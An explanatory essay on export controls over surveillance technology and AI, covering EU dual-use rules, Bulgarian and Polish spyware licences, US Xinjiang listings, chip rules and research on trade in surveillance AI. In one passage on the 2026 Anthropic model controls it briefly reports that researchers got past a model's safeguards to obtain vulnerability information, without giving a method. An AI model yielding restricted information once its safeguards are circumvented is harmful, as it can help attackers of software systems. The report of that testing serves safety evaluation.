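The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) sets common rules for exporting dual-use goods, but national authorities decide on individual licences. Its control list covers six kinds of cyber-surveillance tool, including software that secretly breaks into phones and equipment that intercepts calls. Article 5 adds an end-use control for unlisted cyber-surveillance products.

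Article 5 covers only products "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". The product must do this through computer or telecommunications systems, by tracking, copying, gathering or examining the data in them. The intended use must also be connected with internal repression or with serious violations of human rights or the laws of war.

The EU takes its definition of internal repression from a 2008 policy on arms exports. The definition includes torture, summary executions, disappearances, arbitrary detention and other major human rights violations. Detention in Xinjiang clearly qualifies. A fine for attending a banned march is a less clear case, and would probably qualify only if it counted as a serious violation of the right to assembly.

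An exporter needs a licence if the national authority tells it that a product is, or may be, intended for one of these uses. Otherwise, the exporter must report such an intention only if it is aware of it, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence.

The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) define awareness as "positive knowledge of the intended misuse". A theoretical risk is not enough, but exporters must take steps to inform themselves. Germany's export office is stricter, warning companies in a leaflet that deliberately ignoring obvious signs may be equivalent to knowing. This is close to the American doctrine of wilful blindness. Companies still have a reason not to investigate customers closely, since doing so may lose them the sale.

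Face recognition fits the definition poorly. Under the guidelines, a product must have been designed mainly for covert surveillance, though it may have other uses. Street cameras alone do not qualify, but a complete system that combines cameras with AI could, as could software that analyses stored video. However, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) points out that many of the most worrying systems use cameras that everyone can see, which makes the systems hard to call covert.

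Under the guidelines, surveillance in a public place can still be covert if someone uses the data for purposes that the people filmed do not know about. Passengers on the Moscow underground could see the cameras, but might not have expected police to use them to find a man who had carried a cardboard figure. But the company that wrote the software could reply that it had designed the product to find wanted criminals. Article 5 would very probably cover a European company that offered to build something like the Xinjiang platform, but it could easily miss the general-purpose matching software that most police forces buy.

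SIPRI reported in October 2024 that authorities and companies had made limited use of Article 5, probably because exporters did not know how to apply it. Businesses had asked for worked examples, but the final guidelines contain no case studies.

### The Bulgarian licences

The best evidence of how EU governments apply their export rules comes from phone surveillance, which is a different technology from face recognition but goes through the same licensing offices. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) examines licensing records from 2018 to 2023 for Circles, a surveillance company based in Bulgaria. The Bulgarian government licensed sales to intelligence services, police, armed forces and private companies in 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Morocco, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates. The products included software for locating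 phones, a tool for intercepting calls remotely, and portable devices that capture calls and messages from particular phones.

Bulgaria's economy minister told Human Rights Watch in April that the country does not allow exports that conflict with its human rights commitments, and that the ministry has a policy of "zero tolerance for abuses". Circles did not reply to four letters.

The records have limits as evidence. A licence permits an export but does not prove that one took place, and Human Rights Watch does not know whether Circles used these licences. In a report the month before, it had treated authorisations as actual sales. Some of the licences date from before September 2021, when the current Regulation took effect. Human Rights Watch also did not trace a particular victim to a licensed product. It judged the risk from each country's record, but police in Mexico, for instance, also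 need to find kidnappers.

Still, officials are supposed to judge the risk before anyone is harmed. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) found that Bulgaria had licensed phone-hacking software, interception systems or both for Azerbaijan in 2022. By then, researchers had documented Azerbaijani authorities using such tools against journalists and activists.

All of this involved listed products, so Circles had to apply for a licence and officials could see the product and the customer. A longer list or a broader definition of covert surveillance would have made no difference, because officials already had the power to refuse. The law gives them a lot of discretion. The 2008 arms policy requires governments to refuse a licence when there is a clear risk of internal repression, but the dual-use Regulation only requires them to take that policy into account.

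Poland used the same discretion when it licensed interception systems for Rwanda in 2023. Its economy ministry told Human Rights Watch that several agencies had reviewed the case and found no risk of human rights abuse. The ministry did not explain how it reached this conclusion, which is hard to believe from a government that had reportedly targeted thousands of activists, journalists and politicians with spyware.

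Outsiders can rarely check export licensing decisions. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in January 2024, governments report the types of cyber-surveillance product in one table and the destinations in another. If a country receives one application for phone-hacking software and four for interception equipment, and lists five destinations, readers cannot tell which destination the hacking software was meant for. Human Rights Watch asked all 27 member states for their data. Seven provided it, while France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain were among those that refused or did not answer.

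The Commission says that so few companies export these tools that fuller tables could reveal who they are. The Regulation's preamble gives this some legal support, since it mentions commercial confidentiality and the danger that foreign suppliers will make sales that European authorities refuse. But the Regulation also specifically requires information on applications, broken down by product, issuing country and destination, and its rules are unlikely to restrain a lenient licensing office if nobody can check how the office applies them.

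The Commission also says that member states are "solely responsible" for licensing decisions. It has since expressed concern about reports that authorities in Serbia, one of the licensed destinations, used spyware and phone extraction tools against journalists and activists, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Evropska komisija zabrinuta zbog nalaza HRW o mogućim zloupotrebama špijunskih softvera*. A formal evaluation of the Regulation was due to begin in 2026.

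### The Xinjiang listings

The United States has mostly responded to repression by restricting exports to named buyers. In October 2019 the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List because of their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. They were the regional police authority, 18 local police bureaus, a police college and eight companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

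Suppliers have since needed a licence to send these organisations anything covered by US export law, which includes some foreign products with American parts or technology. For most products, officials refuse the licence by default. But the listing does not stop Hikvision from selling cameras to the Xinjiang police, or to anyone else outside the United States.

Hikvision's revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024. It might have grown faster without the listing, but the listing clearly did not cripple the company. SenseTime raised roughly $740 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange in December 2021, despite a separate US ban on investing in it. In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, another of the eight companies, was renting access to advanced Nvidia chips it could not buy, and that SenseTime had used intermediaries to obtain restricted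 parts.

There is no public evidence that the listings led police in Xinjiang to detain fewer people. A large effect was unlikely, because a Chinese state company had already built the platform, whose simple rules do not need the latest American chips. The listings did make it illegal for US companies to keep supplying the police and these firms without permission, which has some value even if the police found other suppliers.

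### The 2024 proposal on face recognition

In July 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a broader rule that would have added face recognition systems specially designed for mass surveillance or crowd scanning to the US export control list. Ordinary uses, such as unlocking a phone, would have been exempt. The United States already controls exports of fingerprint identification systems as crime control equipment.

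BIS also proposed requiring a licence to send any listed product to "foreign-security end users" in certain countries, including China and Russia. Such users included police at every level of government, prisons, detention camps and the data centres that serve them. Officials would not have had to prove that a particular police bureau intended to repress anyone, or wait until it was on the Entity List.

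The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without finalising the proposal, and its successor does not appear to have adopted it. US officials consider human rights when they review many licence applications, but that helps only if the rules already require a licence for that product or buyer.

### Controls with other aims

Two US measures from 2026 were much more forceful, but neither addressed repression. On 12 June Anthropic shut off access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the government placed export controls on them. According to Techdirt's *export controls* page, the government cited national security and barred every foreign national from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign, so it had to cut off everyone.

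Researchers at Amazon had got past a model's safeguards and obtained information about a handful of software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that these were minor, already known, and could be found with other public models. The interruption was temporary. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Mythos 5 by July, as it described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). A newer public version, Fable 5.2, came out in November.

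In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of the gap that iFlytek had reportedly used. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide substantial computing power to a company based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the bureau sees a high risk that somebody will pass them on.

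BIS justifies the rule by citing the danger that foreign companies will train models that help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or spread disinformation. It does not list domestic repression. The rule may still hinder a Chinese surveillance company that rents a lot of computing power abroad, but a police force that runs a modest face recognition system does not need that much computing power.

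| Measure | What triggers it | Is repression a stated reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang listings, 2019 | The buyer | Yes |
| EU Article 5, 2021 | The end use | Yes |
| US face recognition proposal, 2024 | The product or the buyer | Yes, but it did not take effect |
| Controls on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | The product and the user's nationality | No |
| US rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | The end use or the destination | No |

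The chip rule shows that a government can write an end-use control for a service that doesn't physically cross a border. Using such a control to prevent repression would be harder, because a data centre's operator can look up where a customer has its headquarters, but not whether a police contractor will use the computing power to find a robber or a dissident.

### Who sells surveillance AI, and to whom

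Export controls can work only if the companies that repressive buyers need are based in the countries that apply the controls. In a 2019 index for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Steven Feldstein found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues built on Feldstein's sources and also searched company websites, news reports and a financial database. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting countries and 136 importing ones. China had the most export deals (250), followed by the United States (215).

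The four economists then compared this trade with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics, to account for some countries trading more with each other in general. By this measure, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, while American exports showed no such tendency.

Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, a large but not extraordinary increase, the chance of a Chinese deal that year rose by about 7 to 10 percentage points. The economists found no such pattern in mature democracies, in purchases from the United States, or in purchases of other advanced technologies from China. The timing suggests that governments wanted the technology to control unrest.

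It is much less certain that the imports strengthened these governments. Of 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese AI than the median during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. But chance alone would put at most one of those six democratising countries in the high-import group about 11% of the time. Elections became less free and fair in countries that bought Chinese AI during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues think the purchases and the decline may both result from a ruler's decision to tighten control. They found a similar but less certain decline where such countries had bought AI from the United States.

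The data has other weaknesses. It comes largely from announcements, so it misses secret purchases, and it includes the contract value for only about 5% of deals. Some deals, such as one for a security system for the bridge between Hong Kong and Macau, have little obvious connection to repression. The measure of unrest is broad, since it counts news reports of demands, disapproval and investigations as well as protests and violence.

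Even so, the figures help test a common argument against export controls, that China will supply whatever democracies refuse to sell. The 52 autocracies and weak democracies in the main sample averaged 8.5 deals each in this period. China was the largest single supplier, with about 2.2 of those deals, and American companies had 0.8. That leaves 5.5, or roughly 65%, for sellers in other countries. Germany was second only to China in deals for "smart city" systems, which often include public cameras.

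### What export rules could do about careless buyers

Export controls would have done little to prevent most of the careless harm described so far. Australian officials calculated the Robodebt debts themselves, and American police made the wrongful arrests. But foreign buyers can also be careless with imported AI.

In July 2019 police in Buenos Aires detained Guillermo Ibarrola for six days after the city's live face recognition system flagged him as a robbery suspect. Officials had entered Ibarrola's identity number in the database of wanted people instead of the number of another man with the same name. The matching software reportedly came from NtechLab, a Russian company that also supplied Moscow's camera system.

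The software had recognised Ibarrola correctly, so an accuracy test would not have helped him. He needed officials to check the watchlist entries and police to compare the details before holding him for six days. A supplier could have explained both checks in its documentation and training, whether or not the city followed the advice.

A licensing authority could refuse such a sale or allow it on conditions. Conditions that would make a careless buyer safer could make a repressive buyer more effective, so the authority first has to decide which kind of buyer it has.

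| Licensing decision | Careless buyer | Repressive buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the licence | Prevents the errors but also the benefits | Stops or delays the purchase |
| Require training | Officers learn what a match can and cannot prove | Officers get better at finding their targets |
| Require documentation | Staff know the error rates and necessary checks | Little effect, though courts or journalists may later use it |
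| Require local testing | The buyer can correct the threshold before anyone is arrested | The system finds more of the people the state wants |
| Require after-sale support | The supplier can fix faults and notice misuse | The supplier maintains the system, but can withdraw its help |

Local testing matters because error rates can differ greatly between populations and cameras. Suppose software wrongly flags one person in 10,000 in the seller's country and one in 1,000 in the buyer's. If cameras in the buyer's country scan 50,000 people a day, police there can expect about 50 false alerts daily instead of five. Testers would have to scan around 3,000 local people without a false alert to be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. A city buying thousands of cameras can afford such a trial.

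No major export programme appears to make a licence depend on local accuracy tests or on training the people who review matches. *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5* (Helder, Klaui and colleagues, 2024) explains that, under the EU guidelines, exporters should study how a customer could misuse a product and plan how to limit the harm. But these steps are mainly about abuse, and Human Rights Watch points out that they are voluntary. The US State Department's 2020 guidance on selling surveillance products to foreign governments is also voluntary.

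The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, promotes complete packages of chips, models and applications to foreign buyers. The order requires the packages to include security measures for the AI, but does not require testing it on the people it will be used on. Governments could in principle set conditions that apply after delivery. Germany, for example, sends inspectors abroad to check that certain exported weapons are still with the original buyer. But checking who has a weapon is much simpler than checking whether a detective treats a face match only as a lead.

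Export credit agencies, which help foreign customers finance large purchases, may be better placed to set conditions. They already review the social and environmental risks of big projects under standards agreed through the OECD, and can monitor those projects while the loan is being repaid. They could also ask for a local accuracy test, though only buyers who wanted the credit would have to agree.

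### The EU AI Act stops at the border

The AI Act does not stop companies from exporting systems that it bans in the EU. It applies when someone sells or uses a system in the EU, or uses its output there. A European company can therefore build a banned social scoring system for a customer outside the EU, as long as neither the system nor its output is used in the EU. Amnesty International called this a "dangerous double standard" when lawmakers agreed on the Act in December 2023. Article 5 of the dual-use Regulation might apply to some of these sales, but only if the product met the definition of covert surveillance and somebody knew about the intended abuse.

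The EU's anti-torture regulation sets a precedent for stricter export rules. It bans the export of equipment that has no practical use except torture or execution, regardless of what the seller knows about the buyer's plans. Lawmakers could apply the same reasoning to AI systems they consider unacceptable at home. This would be harder for live face recognition, because the AI Act allows police to use it for some purposes.

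The Act's duties to provide instructions, logging and accuracy information do not automatically apply to exports either. Extending them would help careless foreign buyers at little extra cost, because a company that also sells in the EU will have to prepare most of this material anyway once the duties apply. These measures would also give a repressive buyer less practical help than training or local testing would.

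### Other sellers, downloads and diversion

If one country refuses a sale and another approves it, the refusal may only change who gets the money. This problem is serious for a country acting alone, but less so for a group that includes most of the important sellers. The Wassenaar Arrangement can no longer easily serve as that group because it needs consensus and Russia is a member. SIPRI thought political divisions made the Arrangement unlikely to adopt even a Swiss proposal to control certain phone-hacking tools. Smaller coalitions can move faster, and more than 20 governments have joined a voluntary code on export controls and human rights that the United States helped launch.

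A refusal can also be useful even if it only delays a purchase. Beraja and colleagues found that governments tend to buy in the same year as unrest, so a ministry that has to spend eight months finding another supplier may get its system after the protests are over, though it will still have the system for later protests.

Software is harder to delay because anyone can download a published model without a contract, a customs declaration or a named buyer, and both EU and US controls largely exempt material that is already public. A ministry still needs cameras, computers and people to put a working system together, and export officials can control some of those. But a downloaded model and a few ordinary servers may be enough to read social media posts.

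Buyers can also divert controlled goods through a third country. The new US chip rule therefore requires licences for exports to places where BIS thinks diversion is likely, but each country added means more paperwork for legitimate customers. Tracing a few thousand advanced chips is much easier than tracing ordinary cameras, which buyers can get almost anywhere.

### What buyers lose, and what happens at home

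Police can also use surveillance cameras to find missing children, and a city that cannot buy them loses that benefit. Beraja and colleagues found no clear decline in the quality of elections in mature democracies that imported Chinese surveillance AI, which suggests that the harm depends heavily on the buyer's institutions. This is a good reason to restrict particular end uses and buyers rather than ban a product outright. Choosing these narrower controls means accepting that officials will sometimes misjudge a buyer, and that a government can turn repressive years after the sale.

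Export rules do not restrain a government's treatment of its own people. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted Tal Dilian, who co-founded Circles and later founded the spyware company Intellexa, over the surveillance of Greek journalists, politicians and others. He is appealing. An export licence would not have protected people in Greece from spyware sold and used there. Similarly, if a company elsewhere in the EU sold face recognition software to Hungary's police, the sale would not be an export under the dual-use Regulation, because goods mostly move freely within the EU.

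Privacy International also lists US immigration enforcement as an example of authoritarian spyware use. A government that uses such surveillance at home has less credibility when it refuses to sell similar tools abroad. The refusal can still be right, since a person in Azerbaijan is no safer if Bulgaria approves the licence to be consistent. But the people whom the exporting government watches need domestic law to protect them.
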